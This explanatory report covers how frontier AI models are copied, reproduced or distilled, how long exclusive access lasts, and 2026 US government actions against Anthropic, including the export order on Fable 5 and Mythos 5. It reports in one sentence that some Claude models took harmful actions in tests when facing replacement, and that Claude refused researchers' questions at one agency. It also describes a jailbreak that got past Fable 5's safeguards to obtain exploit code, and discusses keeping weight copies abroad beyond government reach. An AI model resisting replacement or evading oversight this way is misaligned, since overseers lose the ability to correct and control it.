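# How easily frontier AI systems can be copied or reproduced, and how long exclusive access lasts

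## What it takes to copy or reproduce a frontier AI system

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the software and computers that run it. Only a few companies build such systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China. When a company finishes a new system, it is at first the only organisation that can use it. This exclusive access ends when someone else obtains a system of the same ability, either by taking the finished model or by building a similar one. This section covers how people and organisations do this, not whether an AI system could copy itself.

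### Weights, compute and the training recipe

A language model takes in text and computes a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The output depends on the model's weights (also called parameters), a very long list of numbers produced by training. During training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, trillions of tokens for a large one, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's predictions closer to the target. In its background to a report on open models, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes weights as the values that a model has learned in training.

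A model's weights are stored in ordinary files. The file list for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a large model, shows the weights split into 96 numbered files, most of them about 17 gigabytes. Anyone who has the files, a program that fits the model's design, and enough suitable chips can run the model, a process called inference.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. It comes from accelerators, which are chips that do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. Training takes a great deal of compute before anyone can use the model. Producing one answer takes far less, but the total grows as more people use the model.

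The training recipe is everything used to produce the weights: the data, the code, the architecture (the model's internal layout), the settings, and the developers' know-how. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into seven components: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions the developer puts before every request), operational control and records, and people. The recipe is spread over several of these. Someone who has only the weights can work out much of the architecture from them, but cannot read off the data or the failed attempts that taught the developer what to avoid.

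### Access through an API and open-weight release

Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to the developer's machines, which run the model and return an answer. The customer never gets the weights, and the developer can monitor the traffic, refuse requests or close the account. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only in this way, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes.

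Moonshot AI instead released Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. It opened the model on its API on 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A developer cannot undo such a release. NTIA explains that a hosting site can delete the files, but people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means. It adds that the French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. The developer also can no longer see what users do with the model, and users can remove its safeguards by retraining it on new data.

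Licences put some formal limits on this. Metro Libre reports that a company with yearly revenue above $20 million must sign an agreement with Moonshot before offering K3.1 Pro to others as a service. Such a licence constrains firms that a lawsuit could hurt, but NTIA notes that these terms can be hard to enforce.

Releasing a model's weights does not by itself reveal how to train it. Moonshot published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code alongside K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that the company withheld the complete training data and some of the training process. A rival trying to train K3 from scratch would therefore have useful guidance but would still have to guess a good deal.

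### Copying, reproduction and distillation

Replication here means any way of producing a second system. The three ways differ considerably in what they require.

Copying means duplicating the weights file, with or without permission. A download from Hugging Face, a stolen file and a developer's backup are all copies. Copying requires access to the file and somewhere to store it. Making a copy costs almost nothing, and the copy has exactly the same abilities as the original, which neither of the other routes guarantees.

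The expense comes from running the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility, meaning whether a given person has the hardware, money and skill to use it. It calculates the hardware needed to run two of the leading open-weight models at the start of 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even in a compressed form, which cost about $200,000. DeepSeek v3 needs eight of the larger H200 chips, which cost $256,000. Servers, electricity and staff cost extra.

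A copy does not include the recipe for training the model, so its holder has the model as it stood on the day of copying and no ready way to make the next one. It also leaves out whatever the developer keeps outside the weights, such as system prompts, filters on requests and the software that serves the model efficiently. The holder can still modify the model, and NTIA observes that customising a model takes far less computing power and skill than training one from scratch. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3 by changing some of its internal layers and putting it through a large further round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and scores on the results are used to adjust its weights. The computing requirements can still be large. Full retraining of Llama 3.1 takes 3.25 terabytes of memory by Solaiman and colleagues' figures, eight times what it takes to load the compressed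 version.

Reproduction means training a new model of equal ability from a known or guessed recipe. This takes data, training compute and people who have done something similar. It doesn't require access to the original model, so securing that model's weights doesn't prevent it. The new model has different weights and performs about as well on the tests that have been run, but it may be better or worse at other tasks.

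The cost of reproducing a frontier system is hard to pin down. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*, an article in The Decoder, cites a CNBC report, based on one unnamed source, for the figure of about $4.6 million that it reportedly cost to train Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with one trillion parameters. Nobel and colleagues write that openness lets adversaries shortcut "years and billions of dollars" in building systems that rival America's. The two amounts probably measure different things. The few million dollars may be the cost of the chips for one successful training run, while the billions would have to cover data centres, salaries and failed runs as well. A follower who knows the recipe avoids many of the failed runs but still needs the chips. Old prices also don't carry over to new models. NTIA cites an estimate by the Center for a New American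 Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training the leading models doubles about every ten months.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. The new model's developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training examples. This requires a reasonably good model to start from, compute to train it further, and access to the stronger model's answers, which an ordinary API account provides. The answers are cheap. At the $30 per million output tokens that Solaiman and colleagues list for OpenAI's GPT-4, a billion tokens of answers would cost $30,000, not counting the cost of the questions.

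A distilled model learns only what the stronger model's answers show, so it may lack abilities that the questions did not draw out or that the stronger model's developer blocks. The Decoder suggested that K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics could point to distillation, though a model can be weak in those fields for other reasons. Outsiders also cannot distill a model until its developer gives someone outside access to it.

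A rival can start from open weights, apply a method from a published paper, and fill the remaining gaps with answers bought from a stronger model. How much each contributed to the resulting system is then a matter of judgement.

### The arithmetic for a model of known size

Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has a publicly known size of 2.8 trillion parameters. The file's size depends on how many bytes the developer uses to store each one. At one byte each, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, can transfer in about 37 minutes. To run the model, an operator has to hold the whole file in the accelerators' fast memory, which takes at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each.

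One byte per parameter is a convenient middle value. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at half a byte. K3 has the same number of parameters, and its published files take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in four bits, or half a byte, but SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI chips, lists several parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision. These parts account for at least some of the 0.16 terabytes above the 1.4-terabyte estimate.

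| How the weights are stored | File size | Time over a 10 Gbit/s link | Chips of 192 GB to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes | 30 |
| One byte per parameter | 2.8 TB | 37 minutes | 15 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 9 |
| Half a byte per parameter | 1.4 TB | 19 minutes | 8 |

The transfer times and chip counts are calculated rather than measured, and they assume a link that runs at full speed throughout and chips that hold only the weights. Even at 100 megabits per second, the speed of a decent household connection, the 2.8-terabyte file takes only about 62 hours to transfer.

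The chip counts are too low for real use, since a running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Solaiman and colleagues say this usually adds around 20%. For K3, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that the model barely fits into one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the previous B200 chips. The table's nine chips would hold the files, but these servers usually carry eight each, so a ninth chip requires a second server.

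Kimi-K3 can also run on older hardware. The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a working set-up on two servers with eight H200 chips each. Its author tried two programs, one of which worked while the other failed because of a memory bug. Solaiman and colleagues give an early-2025 price of $32,000 for an H200, so the 16 chips would cost about $512,000 at that price.

K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model based on K3, which has 896 specialised blocks ("experts") and selects 16 of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. This reduces the computation needed for each answer but not the memory, because the next token may need any of the other experts.

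Half a million dollars of chips is enough to run a model for a small number of people at a time, but serving the public costs far more. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more accelerators for K3, according to SemiAnalysis, and NVIDIA's *kimi k3* lists configurations of 16, 32 or 48 chips, depending on the type. Even at the old H200 price, 64 chips cost some $2 million, and a service with millions of users needs many times that number. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* argues from this that most people will never experience K3's full abilities on their own machines, even though the model is free to download.

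Copying a frontier model is much easier than running it at scale. Anyone with access to the file containing its weights can copy the product of a whole research programme within an afternoon. Using that copy to do the work of thousands of people requires a data centre, along with the money, electricity and chip supplier needed to build and run one. A thief with 16 accelerators would have the same model as its developer but could produce only a tiny fraction of the developer's output.

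Outsiders cannot make this calculation for the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies do not publish the models' sizes. But transfer time and the number of chips needed both grow in proportion to file size, so a file ten times as large as the 2.8-terabyte one would take a little over six hours to cross the same link and need about 146 of the same chips.

### How long exclusive access lasts

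Exclusive access is the state in which one organisation, or a few people in it, can use a capability that nobody else has. Its duration is the time until the fastest of copying, reproduction and distillation succeeds, counted from the day on which the capability exists inside the developer. With *T*₀ for that day and *T* for the day on which each route first gives someone else the same capability:

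*D* = min(*T*copy, *T*reproduction, *T*distillation) − *T*₀

Exclusive access ends on the earliest of the three dates. A developer that guards its weights perfectly still loses exclusive access if a rival reproduces the model in four months, and keeping the training recipe secret doesn't help once the weights have leaked.

A developer that sells answers through an API still has exclusive access in this sense, because it can change or withdraw the terms on which customers use the capability, and can keep a less restricted version for itself. But once the answers are on sale, a rival can start using them to distil the system.

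Counting from the release date would be easier, since outsiders know it and seldom know *T*₀. It would also give the wrong answer whenever a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. What observers usually measure is a public lag, the time between the release of one model and the release of another that reaches the same level. Suppose the leader holds its model back for *h*₁ months before release and the follower holds back its own for *h*₂. Then

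public lag = *D* + *h*₂ − *h*₁

As a hypothetical example, if the leader waits four months to release its system, the follower waits one, and the public lag between the releases is six months, the leader would have had the capability alone for nine months. The public lag matches the period of exclusive access when both wait equally long, but understates it when the leader waits longer, as a developer worried about misuse might.

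The public record does not establish how long Moonshot had exclusive access to K3.1 Pro. The company opened the API on 23 October and released the weights twelve days later, but outsiders do not know how long it had the finished model before the API opened. Closed models of roughly similar ability already existed, so Moonshot had exclusive access to this particular model but hardly to its capabilities. The released model is also less capable than one Moonshot could have built. Metro Libre reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the training, and on one of Moonshot's own hacking tests the released version solves 81% of the problems, against 90.5% for the unrestricted model.

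A company has exclusive access to a capability when its competitors and governments lack it, and that exclusivity ends when a rival matches it. Inside a company, a few executives or engineers may be able to use a model, or a version without safeguards, that their colleagues cannot. A rival's success ends this group's advantage over the outside world but not its advantage over colleagues. The internal advantage ends when the company releases the model more widely to its staff, a rule changes who may use it, or someone reveals it. Internal exclusivity is also much harder to observe, because the company publishes nothing when it begins. Like someone who steals the weights, the group needs many chips to do much with them. It would have to use a large share of the company's chips, which is difficult to do unnoticed.

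Nine cases, from a model that leaked in 2023 to the restricted hacking models of 2026, bear on three questions. Would a developer that feared seizure or a forced shutdown keep backup copies of its weights out of reach, and could it run them? How fast do others catch up once they know the method behind a new capability, or know only that it works? If catching up takes months, how much power could the leading organisation, or a few people inside it, gain in that time?

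## The US government's orders against Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had two conflicts with the US government in 2026. In the first, the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department barred the company's products from military contracts. In the second, the Commerce Department restricted who could use two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched off the publicly available one for almost three weeks.

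A government has four main ways to act on a private company's model. It can take the weights, forbid people to use the model, compel the company to provide it, or cut the company off from its customers or compute. Only taking the weights gives anyone else a copy.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

*Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that until early 2026 Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The Pentagon had accepted a contract that prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to ensure within 180 days that all its AI contracts allowed "any lawful use," which Anthropic's contract did not.

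Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the meeting, that officials threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act and use its software without its agreement. Anthropic had until 5:01pm on Friday 27 February to comply.

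The Pentagon said that it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical capability (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The Pentagon's spokesman agreed that the disputed uses would be unlawful (Lawfare, 2026), but the two sides could not settle whether the company's contract or the government's own reading of the law should set the limit.

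Amodei held to his position. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation with a six-month transition. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to put its models into classified military systems. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, and it later had to amend the agreement.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

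Congress passed the Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. Its main powers of compulsion are in Title I, which Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analysed during the ultimatum. As Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains, Title I lets the president do three things:

- put the government's orders ahead of a company's other orders;
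- require a company to accept and perform a contract;
- allocate materials, services and facilities, on conditions that he considers necessary for national defence.

Agencies regularly use the power to have their orders filled first, including orders for software. The other two powers are largely untested, though the government used them to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s.

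Whether these powers cover a model depends on what the government asks for. If it wants Claude without the contractual limits, it can argue that the weights and abilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic can answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody. That answer matters because the regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, though the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

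Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refuses certain tasks would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Baker notes that some agencies believe they can compel companies to make things they do not ordinarily make, but he argues that Congress would have to say so clearly, and it hasn't. The government's one textual argument is that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares compelled retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, but the FBI was relying on a weaker statute, so the comparison is limited. Compelled retraining would also raise a free-speech issue, because courts have not settled whether a company's choices in training a model count as expression.

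Rozenshtein does not discuss an order to hand over the weights, and the Act's history suggests that forcing a handover would be difficult. Title II of the original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The government would now have to present a handover as a contract or an allocation. Anthropic sells access to its strongest models, not the weights, so it could again object that the government was demanding something it does not supply. President Biden's 2023 order under the Act also mentioned weights, but it only required companies to report on them, under a separate information-gathering power.

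Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked the Act's financing provisions for oil production on 22 October, so the White House treated at least those provisions as still in force. This doesn't establish whether the Title I powers remained in force after 30 September.

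Hegseth carried out the other threat instead. Rozenshtein points out that the two threats were awkward to combine, because one treats Anthropic's technology as a danger to the military and the other treats it as essential. He adds that the threat of compulsion could be useful to the government even if the government would have lost in court.

### The supply-chain designation and the lawsuits

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. On 3 March Hegseth issued the formal designation under a provision of military procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The government had never used the label against an American company, according to Quartz.

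Amodei said that the notice covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects, while Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers. The scope mattered because Microsoft, Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their cloud services. A ban on all dealings between military contractors and Anthropic could have hurt Anthropic far more than the loss of defence work.

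Hegseth told Congress that the designation rested partly on a risk analysis by his department, and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The government later gave the courts more specific reasons. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a potential military operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. Whatever the motives behind this designation, any military that builds a system around a model whose limits it did not choose faces that problem.

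Anthropic challenged the two designations separately and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under procurement law and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. The statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the court found no such motive. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

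On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as a harmless error. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, prompted the order. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

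The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority's ruling relied instead on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates. If Anthropic can't access the deployed model, a copy of the weights is probably running on machines outside its control. That wouldn't by itself give the Pentagon the right to duplicate or retrain the model.

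On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. In their brief, they stressed that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and called this a sign of pretext (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

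The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime, the FASCSA order remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts despite Anthropic's victory in California.

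### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has strong protections against misuse. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, as it had with an earlier preview in April.

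At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, the letter required the company to get an individual licence before any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any foreign destination, or to any foreign person wherever they were. It also covered deemed exports, which means giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for breaches. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed controls.

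The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic disabled them for all customers that evening because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Many requests come from software rather than directly from a person, so a foreign employee of an American firm might use Fable 5 through an internal tool without Anthropic knowing who the user was. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. National Law Review calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

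A report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. The administration feared that hostile actors would use such prompts, known as jailbreaks, to obtain the abilities that Anthropic had tried to block. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) notes that the administration had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that Amodei had resisted.

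Anthropic objected that this jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, many less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, so a general rule of withdrawing models over minor ones would stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

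These test results come from the company with the most to gain from them, and the government has not published its own evidence. If the results are right, this jailbreak was a weak reason for such a broad order. The government's wider concern is easier to understand. Anthropic says the underlying model is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept this ability from the public. Within three days of release, officials had learned of a gap in those safeguards and could not immediately tell how large it was.

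### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and its co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Bove reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, almost 19 days after Anthropic disabled it. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners.

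Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong.

The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before broad release. It said it would quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and set aside staff and compute for joint research. Anthropic describes these as its own commitments, some of which continue earlier cooperation. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what the government had required of the company. The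 dispute ended without a court ruling on whether Commerce may control access to a model in this way.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed a release under government pressure. Two White House offices asked it to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company did not want to release models this way in the long term. About 20 organisations got access at first, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

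OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after tests by CAISI and further meetings. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" following discussions with the administration. Accounts differ on how voluntary the delay was. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies need no permission, and that Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing of new models. But sources cited by Tom's Hardware say that Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. The request had no known legal force, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market.

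Axios named only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had recently had to limit their strongest models. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the week GPT-5.6 launched.

### The four powers compared

| Power | What the government does | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the weights | Seizes the files or forces the company to hand them over | No known use |
| Forbidding access | Bars some or all people from using the model | The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5; by request only, the limits on GPT-5.6 |
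| Compelling service | Makes the company provide the model on the government's terms | Threatened under the Defense Production Act |
| Cutting off customers or compute | Stops others from buying the model, or from supplying the company with chips | The supply-chain designation, for military customers; no known action against compute |

Anthropic kept its weights and chips throughout both disputes. It complied with each order, challenged the designation in court, and negotiated over the export controls, so a backup copy would not have resolved either dispute.

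Forbidding access was the fastest power the government used. The designation came with a six-month transition, whereas the export order took two leading models out of service within hours. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American ones, so for two weeks some Americans at the company may have been almost the only people who could lawfully use Mythos 5, though outsiders do not know whether they did. A government that restricts a model because it fears misuse can therefore prolong the developer's exclusive access, at least until a rival catches up.

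The order could also have restricted copying, because it covered exports of the models themselves as well as their answers. Anthropic would probably have needed a licence to send a copy of the weights abroad. A developer that wanted a copy outside the government's reach would have had to move it before the letter arrived.

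## Would a developer keep copies beyond the reach of seizure or shutdown?

Developers of frontier models already keep many copies of their weights, mostly to serve customers. Each group of chips that answers requests holds the whole model in its fast memory, so a popular model probably exists in hundreds or thousands of running copies. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the ethics of keeping old models, notes that different parts of a single conversation sometimes run on hardware in different places. Anthropic also sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so all three companies' data centres probably hold the same weights. Running copies are lost when the power goes off, so developers also keep the files on ordinary storage.

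These redundant copies sit on machines that the developer or its suppliers operate under ordinary contracts, so they are not evidence that anyone is hiding copies. Some may be abroad, because cloud companies serve foreign customers from foreign data centres, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft are still subject to American courts. No public evidence shows that any frontier developer has placed a copy of a closed model where its own government couldn't reach it. A well-hidden copy would leave no such evidence, so judging whether one is likely requires considering what a developer would gain from it.

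In one documented case, a developer gave the government a copy of a closed model's weights. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), in May 2025 an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The weights were carried in locked metal briefcases under armed guard because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer runs on a classified network with no outside connection. That copy does not protect OpenAI against the government, but the government may be able to keep running o3 even if OpenAI withdraws it everywhere else.

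### What developers promise to keep

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hopes that preservation will make this less likely. The company also thinks models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though it calls this speculative. It does not list protection against seizure or forced shutdown as a reason.

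Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights does not specify how many copies it will keep or where, so a single copy in California would satisfy it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that the promise also ends if the company does, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case. If a government dissolved Anthropic, the promise would lapse just when a backup against seizure was needed.

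Storing a model costs far less than keeping it in service. *Model weight preservation* reports that three chatbots each estimated the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at under $100 a year. The chatbots didn't know the model's real size, so these are guesses, but storage would be a trivial expense for Anthropic even if they were a hundred times too low. Anthropic says the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with the number it offers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) explains that Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first full retirement under its new commitments. The company kept that model available as an exception and made no such commitment for later ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. In *Model deprecations*, a page for customers, Anthropic says it hopes to make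 past models available again at some point.

Other developers appear to have promised less than Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on the industry, called Anthropic's steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs", though he assumed Anthropic had been keeping its weights anyway. Other developers probably keep theirs too. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and users protested, it quickly brought the model back, which it could not have done without the weights.

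### What a backup copy protects against

A developer keeping a backup copy would have to plan for more than a raid on a data centre. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes formal seizure of a company as the most extreme of a range of controls over who holds a model, who may release it and who may use it. The table lists these legal threats alongside the accidents and attacks that any company plans for.

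| Threat | What a backup copy restores | What the developer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, such as a fire or mistaken deletion | The whole model | Very little, if the copy was in another building |
| Sabotage by an employee or intruder | The model, if the saboteur could not reach the copy | Certainty that nobody altered the copy |
| Physical seizure of machines | Possession of the file | Exclusive access, since the government now has the model too |
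| Court order against using the model | Nothing the developer may lawfully use | Permission |
| Export licence rule | Nothing it may lawfully send or offer abroad | A licence |
| Arrest of staff | The file, if someone still at liberty can open it | People who can run and improve the model |
| Loss of compute | Nothing | Chips, electricity and a data centre |

Protection against sabotage depends on how the developer stores the copy. An employee with administrator rights, or an intruder using that employee's account, can delete every copy that the account can reach. An offline copy helps if other people control access to it. The developer also needs to record a hash, a short number computed from a file's contents, because a saboteur might quietly alter the model instead of deleting it. If someone changes the weights, their hash will no longer match the recorded one.

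A backup doesn't stop officials who seize a developer's machines from using the model, because those machines already contain it. To stop the developer from using it, though, officials have to seize every copy or have it deleted, and a backup in another building survives the first raid. They can then order the company to surrender or delete the remaining copies.

A shutdown order applies to the company and its staff wherever the weights are stored. An American company with a copy in Switzerland would still have to obey an American court, and managers who refused could go to prison for contempt. The June 2026 export order likewise took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service even though Anthropic still held the weights.

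Arrests are harder to plan for. A company could split the password to a backup so that any three of five people could open it, and station some of them abroad. To run the model, those people would need, besides the weights, the architecture and the inference code, which *Model weight preservation* counts as part of what a developer has to preserve. A closed model may also depend on internal software that only a few employees understand.

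A backup also cannot replace lost compute. A company that had a hidden copy of its model but no data centre would lose nearly all its business.

### Moving a copy abroad

Under an export licence rule, making a backup abroad can itself be an offence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June letter relied on two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. The article describes it as novel for the department to claim jurisdiction over a model in this way and to treat access to a model as an export. Sending the weights to a foreign server looks much more like an ordinary export than a foreigner's chat session does,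 so it would probably be easier to prosecute.

Once an order like the June letter arrives, the law, rather than the size of the file, is the obstacle to moving a copy of the model. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). In that time, a 10-gigabit-per-second link at full speed can move 6.75 terabytes, which is more than the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up at two bytes per parameter.

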